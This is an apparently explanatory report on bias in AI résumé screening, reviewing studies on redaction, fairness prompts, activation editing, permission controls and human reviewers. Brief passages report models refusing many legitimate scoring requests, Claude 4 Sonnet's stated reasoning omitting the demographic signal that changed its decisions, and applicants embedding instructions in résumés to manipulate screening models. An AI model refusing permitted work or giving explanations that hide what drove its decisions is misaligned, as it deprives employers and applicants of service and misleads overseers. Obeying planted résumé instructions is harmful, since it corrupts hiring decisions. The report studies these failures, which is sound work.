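*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study that found models favouring women, tested name redaction with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that detects personal information. Each of the 60 résumés appeared under 12 male and 12 female names, and the filter found every name. With names visible, résumés with female names scored 0.139 points higher on a ten-point scale. Redaction removed 0.135 points of that gap.

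This result is weaker than it looks, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Once the filter replaced the name with a placeholder, the versions were identical, so no real difference could remain. The test shows that the filter works on Japanese names and that the name alone had produced the gap, but not what happens when the rest of the résumé also differs. The identical versions still received different scores in 17% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so ordinary variation changed a single applicant's score much more than the name had.

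Redaction also led GPT-4o to unexpectedly refuse 42% of the requests in which the placeholder replaced the name. The researchers attributed this to a conflict with the model's safety filter. An employer using such a system would have to send those applications to a person or leave them unscored.

Real résumés contain many other cues to sex and origin. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts the well-known case of a résumé-ranking model at Amazon that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", a penalty that deleting applicants' names would not have prevented.

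In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured which résumé cues most reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore and added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They varied that section to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, which produced 4,000 versions. They then asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and scored the guesses with the F1 measure. F1 combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of each group's members that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

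To see which cues mattered, they removed them one kind at a time for one model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| Cues left in the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The models tested could infer ethnicity from a single line about languages, but needed several weaker cues together to infer gender. With all the cues, F1 ranged across models from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

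An employer cannot conclude from the table that it should delete languages as well as names. Languages were always the last cue removed, so the table never shows what activities alone reveal about ethnicity. Chen and Xiao tested this with their Sydney résumés, which all listed professional proficiency in English and differed only in the sentences on community work and interests. Nine models each read one résumé at a time and either named the candidate's background or answered that they could not tell. They were right 76% of the time on average.

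When the cues were explicit, every model identified the applicant's background correctly every time. With the faintest cues, the models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69%, but they still tended to name a background even though they could answer "cannot determine". A wrong guess can matter too, since a model might treat an applicant according to an origin she does not have.

Grammar can also reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined résumés that language models had written in German, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. The job title *Buchhalterin*, for example, identifies an accountant as a woman even if her name is removed. The study concludes that grammatical gender and word choice give software additional ways to recover what anonymisation was meant to hide.

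A model may not use what it can infer about a candidate, and the evidence on whether models do so conflicts. Tan and colleagues found consistent differences between groups. Résumé versions suggesting Chinese men ranked first most often, Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above Indian and Malay ones, and the order was broadly similar across 18 models. The best and worst groups differed by an average of six to seven percentage points, both in the share of comparisons they won and in how often their résumés reached the top score for a job. Chen and Xiao, however, found no detectable effect of background on their models' screening scores.

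The two tests used different measures and different cues. Tan and colleagues counted only whether a résumé reached the top score among 41 versions, so a one-point difference could decide the result, while Chen and Xiao compared average scores. In a separate check, Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models tested, although none of the advertisements required a language. Perhaps languages affect scores because they look like a qualification, while a hobby has little effect even when the models can identify what it implies. Neither study tested that explanation.

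Both studies used invented résumés with fairly stereotyped cues, such as volunteering at a mosque or building custom PCs, so real résumés may reveal less about the applicant. Neither study tested age. For the 52-year-old payroll applicant from Kraków, a filter that removed only her name would leave her Polish university, her languages and three decades of dated jobs.

Software can remove a languages field by rule, but Chen and Xiao point out that when background details are spread through ordinary sentences, whole sections have to be removed. That would hurt applicants with little paid experience, who use such sections to show what they can do. A human reviewer could also notice the cues that remain. Tan and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to guess gender and ethnicity, and with all the cues visible they reached an F1 of 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

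### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing a model to disregard sex and origin takes almost no effort and leaves the résumé unchanged. It is also one of the few measures available to an employer who rents a model and cannot modify it.

The Japanese study tested one such instruction on five models, telling them to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The advantage for women in overall scores fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.068 points, roughly 40% of the gap, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women was slightly stronger with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording and acknowledge that another might work better.

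*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three wordings that did somewhat better. They told the model not to discriminate, told it to ignore race and gender, or asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. All three partly reduced the biases, but in some cases a model that had favoured a group became biased against it. The study also compared the model's answers with those it gave when it truly lacked the information, which is a better test than the size of the gap between groups. The instructions moved its answers further from this baseline. A model can thus treat two groups more equally and still decide differently from how it would have decided without the information, for example by answering yes more often for everyone.

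Describing the model as a fair-minded expert was no more dependable. In the salary test by Keita and colleagues, the "senior expert" had formal ethics or fairness training and used standardised frameworks, while the ordinary recruiter had no training against bias and relied on intuition under time pressure. Switching from the recruiter to the expert widened the gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others. The descriptions also differed in years of experience, so the test can't isolate the effect of the fairness training.

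Some earlier studies had reported that simple instructions removed bias almost entirely. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows why these results might not carry over to employers. Karvonen and Marks wrote four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. When they used these with short prompts like those in the earlier studies, the gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

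All of these gaps favoured Black candidates. The gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but removing it made little difference. Every scenario included an anti-bias instruction, so the comparison does not show whether the instructions were too weak or were pushing the models to overcorrect.

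The gaps also appeared and disappeared in ways that were hard for an employer to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta scenario, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. (Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) An employer that had carefully tested and approved a prompt could therefore reintroduce a gap by becoming more selective.

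Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. When Tan and colleagues had their 18 models explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it, the decisions did not become fairer overall. The average gap between groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern.

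These results seem to contradict HireWatch, where a few sentences about the law removed most of the unlawful choices. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A model told to follow the law can check a written question about childcare against a rule, but when a first name slightly raises a score, there is no visible step at which the rule would apply. If this is right, instructions can help against a recruiter's unlawful request but do little to stop a name from affecting the model's scores.

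### Editing the model's internal calculations

Engineers can also intervene inside the model. A language model represents each token it reads, at each of its layers, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Features such as a candidate's apparent gender often correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so that activations for men's résumés lie further along it than those for women's.

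Karvonen and Marks located the directions for race and gender and then neutralised them, using a technique called affine concept editing. For race, they ran the model on texts about White and Black people and averaged the activations at each layer. Call the two averages m₁ and m₂, and let σ be the standard deviation of each number in the list. Then:

- The direction is u = (m₁ − m₂)/σ, scaled to length 1.
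- The neutral point is b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u), halfway between the two groups along that direction.
- Each new activation v becomes v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the White average lies at 3 and the Black average at 1, so b is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8, and one at 1.1 moves forward by 0.9. Both end up at 2, so the later layers receive no difference between them along that direction. Everything else in the activation stays the same. The edit applies to every token and every layer, for both race and gender.

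The edit reduced gaps that the instructions had not removed. Across four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change, the gaps after the edit were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The mean acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8% where the models had not been biased before the edit.

Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit against a proxy for race. They took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit shrank that gap too, although the race direction had been found in simple texts that stated or implied race in other ways. Redaction could shrink the gap only by deleting the university.

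The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure how well a model selects job candidates, so the edit's effect on that ability remains unknown. A cruder version of the edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

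These results also call for caution because the résumés all came from information technology, most prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the directions covered only Black and White, male and female. Age may be harder to capture in a single direction, because it changes gradually and shows up throughout a career history. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on two smaller models, that removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

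Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. The closest work from 2026 is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, which located a direction for perceived expertise in models' activations and shifted the activations along it. This changed hiring rates in every model tested, which supports the idea that such directions influence decisions. The study also found that tests of a model's answers often underestimate the distinctions it makes internally. A model whose race and gender gaps have disappeared from one set of hiring decisions might therefore still have associations that affect another set.

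### Who may set or waive a criterion

The guardrails described so far limit what the model does with a request, but others limit who can make it. For instance, an ordinary recruiter might be allowed to request an assessment, while only an administrator can change a requirement or approve an exception to it.

Roy and colleagues built a screening system on this principle. The application checks who the user is and passes that person's permissions to the model, separately from anything the user types. It also marks the résumé as evidence, so that the model doesn't treat text in it as instructions. They tested four models with requests from people who lacked the necessary permission. The controls cut the share of these requests that succeeded from about 65% to about 1%. The success rate of instructions that an applicant had placed inside a résumé fell from about 96% to below 6%. The effect of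 the controls varied by model and situation.

A model that refused every change would score perfectly on that test but be useless to an employer with a good reason for an exception, so Roy and colleagues also checked whether the models still carried out requests from authorised users. They found that a successful manipulation could leave the stated reasons inconsistent with the decision, and that such mismatches also occurred when the decision stayed the same. A reviewer who reads only the explanation might not notice the mismatch.

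The test covered requests to waive qualifications, but none to select by age, sex or origin. A permission system would treat "under 35" like any other criterion, blocking a recruiter who lacks the right to add it and allowing an administrator who has that right. It would narrow down who could have set the criterion, which would help an investigator afterwards. The model can also ignore the permissions, because they reach it as text in its prompt. Users would find it harder to argue their way past ordinary software that refuses to save a forbidden criterion, though that software would catch only the wordings its developers had anticipated.

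### Comparing the guardrails

The tests used different models and outcomes, so their results cannot be used to rank the guardrails. They indicate which of the three routes into a decision each guardrail can block.

| Guardrail | Unlawful request from a user | Model's reaction to a name | Proxy | Cost found in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to obey the law or be fair | Large reduction for interview questions | Unreliable | Unreliable for colleges | None measured |
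| De-identification | No effect expected | Removed with the name | Remains in languages, activities and wording | 42% refusals by GPT-4o |
| Editing race and gender directions | Not tested | Gap below 2.5 points | Gap much smaller for colleges | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Permission rules | Blocks most requests from unauthorised users | No effect expected | No effect expected | None reported |

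De-identification and internal editing mainly protect against a model's reactions, while permission rules and legal instructions mainly protect against a recruiter's requests. An employer that wants both protections would have to combine these measures, which can work differently together than they do alone, as the clash between redaction and GPT-4o's safety filter showed. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. They chose the works to illustrate the field's development, so the count does not describe the whole literature.

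The evidence is weakest for age. HireWatch has no age questions, Karvonen and Marks did not look for an age direction, and the tests of de-identification by Tan and colleagues and by Chen and Xiao covered ethnicity or gender. A vendor who promises that its agent disregards age therefore has very little published evidence that any of these methods would achieve this.

Whether an employer can switch a guardrail off depends mostly on who runs the model. A company that builds its own agent controls all the guardrails. It can delete a sentence from the prompt or turn off the redaction step in minutes, and nobody outside would know. A company that buys a finished product usually cannot change the vendor's standing instructions or the model's internal numbers, but it still supplies the job brief, the company policy and a description of its culture. HireWatch and the Meta scenario show that such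 texts can weaken an instruction even if nobody removes it.

Internal editing is harder to disturb in this way because it changes the activations directly while the model reads the prompt, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. But the published method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An employer or vendor that rents a closed model from another company has to rely on that company to do the editing. Editing also would not stop a model from applying an unnecessary language requirement in the brief.

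## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Reviewers must correct any bias that the guardrails leave in an agent's recommendations. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, can lead them to advance a weak applicant whom the agent recommended or overlook a strong one whom it ranked low. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It may lead reviewers to resist a biased agent, but also to override a fair one in favour of applicants they like.

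Researchers test for both by giving people candidates to choose from, controlling how biased the advice is, and comparing their choices with those made without advice.

### Advice about equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Eight were high-paying, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paying, such as housekeeper and usher. In each of four scenarios, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

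Two of the five candidates were White, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). To make these four about equally qualified, the team had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation, asked other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race. All the candidates were men, so the experiment could not measure bias by sex.

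Participants saw the first scenario without advice. In the other three, shown in random order, a simulated AI marked some candidates as recommended. Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. Moderately biased advice preferred White candidates about three quarters of the time, a rate the team copied from three real embedding models it had tested on résumés. Other participants saw biases of the same size in the opposite direction.

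Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates has to take two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which participants picked two White candidates.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
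| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the AI's advice was moderately biased, they followed it so closely that their selection rate did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it slightly less closely. The evidence for moderate bias is somewhat weaker, because three of its eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

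For the well-paid jobs, the often-quoted 90% figure corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58 under severe bias. The ratio was 0.71 under moderate bias. Both fail the four-fifths rule, while choices made without advice had a ratio of 0.99. The 90% figure is not the share of chosen candidates who were White, because even a participant who followed severely biased advice exactly had to pick someone from the other group.

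Using equally qualified candidates makes the result easy to interpret but limits what it shows. A participant who cannot tell two candidates apart has little reason to go against the AI's advice and may use it as a tie-breaker. The experiment shows that people follow an AI's preference between equally qualified candidates, which matters when dozens of applicants are close to a cut-off. It could not test whether they would accept a clearly worse candidate on the AI's advice, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one.

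The participants were not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues found them through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and they most often described their experience of hiring or managing people as "a small amount". In an exploratory analysis, this experience made no measurable difference to their choices. The team also removed 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios (15%) because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the advice, which left 1,526. Researchers normally remove careless answers, but an employer cannot do the same with careless reviewers' decisions.

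Participants who said that the recommendations had not been important to them resisted some biased advice but not all of it. Severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, favouring White men for well-paid jobs and others for poorly paid ones, moved their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes moved them by about 49. Perhaps people watch for the kind of discrimination they have heard of and miss the reverse. This matters because several newer models slightly favour Black and female names.

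### Professionals who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living. Half worked in human resources and half in banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and then played a game in which they could repay or keep a loan. That summer, each HR professional chose whom to "hire" from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more when the chosen applicant had solved more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to and earned what the borrower repaid. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence.

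A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The last third had a "fair" AI, trained without gender and nationality. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain that they first tried bias-correction software but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once. They therefore deleted the two inputs, so the AI was fair only in the sense of fairness through unawareness.

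The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs for being a man. Few reviewers in real companies know this much about their software.

The centre's two public summaries make statements that seem to conflict, but the full results support both. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the final report, stated that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the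 time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was about the same for both AIs. The advice therefore had little influence, and knowing that it was discriminatory did not reduce that influence.

The AI's recommendations had only a weak influence, but across almost 17,000 choices they still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with the generic AI, although the more detailed analysis in the full report finds that reversal mainly among male professionals. The generic AI also lowered Italians' chances. The fair AI did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants, as one would expect if people mostly rely on their own judgement.

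Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences predicted their later choices about equally strongly whether they had either AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a prejudiced reviewer could take a fair AI's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. The same result seems to conflict with the conference paper's conclusion that people followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. If they did, their preferences should have predicted their choices more strongly when they had that AI.

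The professionals were also poor judges of the applicants. In the HR group, those without AI chose people who had solved 59 sums on average, no better than picking at random, and those with either AI chose people who had solved 60. Following the generic AI every time would have raised the average to 65, and following the fair one to 61. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the AIs had learned from the same 528 applicants. Still, the reviewers earned most by following the discriminatory advice, and they lacked the independent knowledge of applicants' ability needed to correct a biased ranking.

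Afterwards the team interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective the AI should take and answered that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest why reviewers did so little to resist a visible bias, which they may have taken for company policy.

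### A task with right and wrong answers

In both experiments so far, it is hard to say which candidate a reviewer should have chosen. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, used a task with a correct answer. They collected professional biographies from the web, removed the names and job titles, and showed them to online workers in the United States eight at a time. The workers had to pick out the four people in one occupation from four in another that models often confuse with it, such as surgeons and physicians. Each set had equal numbers of women and men from each occupation.

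Some workers had no help. Others saw picks from one of three models: a coin toss, a simple model based only on which words occur, and a neural network. The experiment produced 38,400 judgements. Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of women in the right occupation whom the workers found, minus the same share for men. A gap of zero corresponds to equal opportunity. The table shows the gap in percentage points for four of the six occupations. Positive figures favour women, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

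| Occupation | Workers alone | Word model alone | Workers with word model | Neural network alone | Workers with neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paralegal | +9* | +23* | +15* | +11* | +3 |
| Teacher | +10* | +4 | +7 | +3 | +2 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −16* | −16* | −7* | −3 |
| Physician | −2 | +5 | +6 | +9* | 0 |

Workers with the word model had large gaps for paralegals and surgeons, in the same direction as the model's. Workers with the neural network had no significant gap in any occupation, which made their decisions fairer than those of either people or the network alone. The paper's text describes the network as unbiased, but its figures show significant gaps for the network in three occupations.

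For surgeons, workers who received random picks also had a significant 13-point gap in favour of men, although the picks themselves had no significant gap. Some of the bias that seems to come from the word model may therefore be the workers' own.

When the word model was wrong about a candidate, the workers still agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. When the neural network was wrong, they agreed with it 50% to 66% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust a word-based model's choices more because they are easier to understand. That is a guess, since the screen looked the same for every model and showed no reasons for the choices. The word model still helped overall, as workers found 66% to 75% of the right people with it and 52% to 61% without it. The word model alone found 78% to 87%.

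### Noticing a bias and acting on it

A reviewer could correct bad scores without recognising the pattern behind them. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people helped to fill two jobs from a pool of German and Turkish candidates. An algorithm had apparently scored every candidate, and participants could edit the scores before the algorithm made the final selection. One group received unbiased scores and the other biased ones.

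When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of participants shown biased scores had not noticed the bias. Yet the group shown biased scores changed more scores overall than the group shown unbiased ones. They may have seen that two similar applicants had different scores and adjusted them case by case. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people resist biased advice, though more changes do not guarantee that Turkish and German applicants ended up with equal scores. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the people they were judging were also more likely to miss the bias, so whether it is corrected may depend on the reviewer.

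Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach connect this with selective adherence, the habit of accepting a machine's advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. They cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias. Participants did, however, rely more on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

### Age

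No well-known experiment has tested whether reviewers correct an agent that marks down older applicants. The closest is *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* (Hofeditz, Clausen and colleagues, 2022), which instead tested whether an AI that recommends disadvantaged candidates can reduce discrimination by people. The 194 participants used a mock recruitment platform set in Germany. Some candidates were women, some had Turkish names, and some were aged 51 to 57 instead of 33 to 39. The payroll applicant from Kraków, who is 52, would have been in the older group.

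The recommendations appeared to reduce discrimination against older candidates and women. They did not help candidates with Turkish names, whom participants seemed to choose less often. It would be risky to assume that advice against older applicants would have an equally strong effect, or that these findings would carry over to working recruiters.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers some indirect evidence on age. Only 1% of the professionals said they preferred applicants from the oldest age group, and without AI the professionals overall tended to choose younger applicants. Both AIs used age as an input, including the one the researchers called fair, although an employer could reasonably expect a system with that label to disregard age.

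### Remedies for reviewers

Showing reviewers the agent's reasons may not help them catch bad advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that it did not help in a personnel selection task. Hofeditz and colleagues found that the effect of an explanation varied with the kind of candidate. In the Joint Research Centre's study, everyone with an AI saw an explanation, so the study cannot show what explanations add. However, reviewers followed the advice as often when the explanation showed a discriminatory reason, in plain symbols, as when it did not.

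That study also in effect tested a warning. One group heard that its AI might lead them to discriminate, and the other heard that its AI would not. The two groups followed the advice equally often and later rated the AIs as equally fair. A warning might do more if it came with an instruction, like the legal reminder given to HR professionals in HireWatch, although those professionals could check each question against a rule.

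The evidence on training comes mainly from Wilson and colleagues. Half of their participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Many employers use it in courses on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For well-paid jobs, their preference was 13% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For poorly paid jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower.

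This finding is weaker than it first appears. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how participants treated the two kinds of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The figures also average over every kind of advice, including no advice, so they do not show that the test reduced the AI's influence on anyone. Participants screened the résumés within minutes of taking the test, whereas a recruiter might take a course once a year. Their scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded of stereotypes. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a consistent result from a 2021 study by Jussupow and others, in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI.

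None of these experiments compared reviewers who decided before seeing the advice with reviewers who did not. There is good reason to expect deciding first to help, because people often treat advice as a starting point and don't move far enough away from it. Wilson's participants always did a scenario without advice first, and they still followed the advice in later ones. The European professionals wrote down their own criteria beforehand, which may be one reason they followed the AI so little, but all of them did this, so there was no comparison group. The experiments didn't test slower review either. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether more time would have changed the result.

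Employers can also change what the reviewer sees. In the 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues, gender-balanced shortlists left no significant bias in 10 of 14 professions. Obstetricians and gynaecologists were one of the exceptions. For them, 16 of 100 participants chose four women and no men, when chance would have produced one or two such participants. The researchers report that bias appeared in people's later choices but not in their first. But for this specialty, women made up 59% of first choices and 60% of all choices, so the bias in first choices was about as large, and there were too few of those choices to establish it. In some other professions, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out. An employer could therefore find no bias among its reviewers as a group even though an applicant's chances depend on which reviewer reads her file.

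Changing the advice had the most consistent effects. Wilson's participants chose equally when recommendations were neutral, the fair AI removed the professionals' preference for women, and the neural network brought its users' gaps close to zero. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite two field experiments in technology recruitment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in which AI helped to close the gender gap, partly by correcting what evaluators believed about women. These results suggest that it is better to fix the agent than to rely on reviewers to compensate for it. The main exception is that the fair AI did not change German professionals' preference for Germans. The experts and policymakers the Joint Research Centre consulted wanted employers to monitor final outcomes and review overrides for such cases, but the centre did not test either measure.

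### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they knew about the bias | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and colleagues | US online participants | Nothing | Matched moderate bias; 85% to 91% went along with severe bias |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Researchers told them | Chose strongly recommended applicants 55% of the time |
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | US online workers | Nothing | Agreed with 50% to 81% of a trained model's mistakes |
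| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Online participants | Nothing; about 60% never noticed | Changed biased scores more often than unbiased ones |

These experiments don't establish that professionals resist advice and lay people don't, because they differ in too many other ways. The European professionals earned more if they chose well, while Wilson's participants received a flat $8.65. The professionals compared two short lists of characteristics, while Wilson's participants had to review five résumés under time pressure, which makes a ready-made answer more attractive.

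The choices reviewers faced also differed. Wilson's candidates were deliberately made equally good, so the advice was often the only difference between them. In the European study, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had already said which of these they valued. They could therefore choose using their own criteria, although those criteria didn't help predict who could add quickly.

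The visibility of the bias only partly explains whether reviewers corrected it. Wilson's participants could hardly have detected a pattern, since each saw only a few recommendations at a time and believed the study was about efficiency, which would explain why they complied. But the professionals knew about the bias and still gave the discriminatory AI as much weight as the fair one. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants mostly did not know about the bias, yet they corrected it. Being able to edit each score may have helped by prompting them to check applicants one at a time, although the researchers did not test this.

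### What a simulated task cannot show

No real jobs depended on the decisions in these experiments. The participants had no hiring manager waiting for a shortlist, and they would not have to work with the person they chose or defend the choice to a tribunal. Such pressures could make real reviewers more careful, or more deferential, since agreeing with the company's software is easy to justify. The sessions were also short. A recruiter who uses the same agent for months may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop checking because it is usually right. Evidence on that has to come from recruiters at work, such as those Kaya and Bogers studied on a Danish job portal.

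The simulated biases were also much larger than those that audits find in most newer models. The moderate bias in Wilson's experiment favoured one group about three times out of four, whereas the typical gap between Black and White names in newer models is below one percentage point. Even a careful reviewer could not see so small a gap in a stack of résumés. It shows up only when someone compares selection rates across hundreds or thousands of applicants. The most recent of these experiments ran in about January 2025, and no comparable test with a 2026 agent seems to have been published.

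The experiments made correction easier in one respect than it often is at work, because participants could still consider applicants the AI had not favored. Wilson's participants could read the résumés that the AI had not recommended, the European professionals saw both applicants in every pair, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants could raise a low score.

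## What deployed systems show

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, look for candidates to fill employers' vacancies. Since 2023 they have started each vacancy with a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI. They can use the list or ignore it, and can also search the whole database of over 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 of these vacancies over the 27 months to July 2025. Recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, or an average of 23 times per vacancy. Of the two researchers, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data.

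### Whom the Danish recruiters contacted

Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be selected than men. To estimate whom the AI would have selected alone, they took as many people from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for each vacancy.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| AI's top picks, all vacancies | 0.699 |
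| AI's top picks, where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after review | 0.791 |
| Contacted through searches after reviewing the list | 0.876 |
| All contacts where recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| All contacts where recruiters ignored the list | 0.813 |

Where recruiters used the list, their review raised the score from 0.710 to 0.791, just short of the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Their later searches raised the combined score to 0.854, which implies that roughly three quarters of the contacts in these vacancies came from the searches and a quarter from the list. Much of the improvement therefore depended on recruiters searching beyond the AI's recommendations, which a reviewer who receives only a shortlist cannot do.

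Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce fairer lists than either alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of review, because nobody assigned the vacancies at random. Recruiters decided each time whether to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. If they used it mostly where suitable women were easier to find, those vacancies would score higher under any method.

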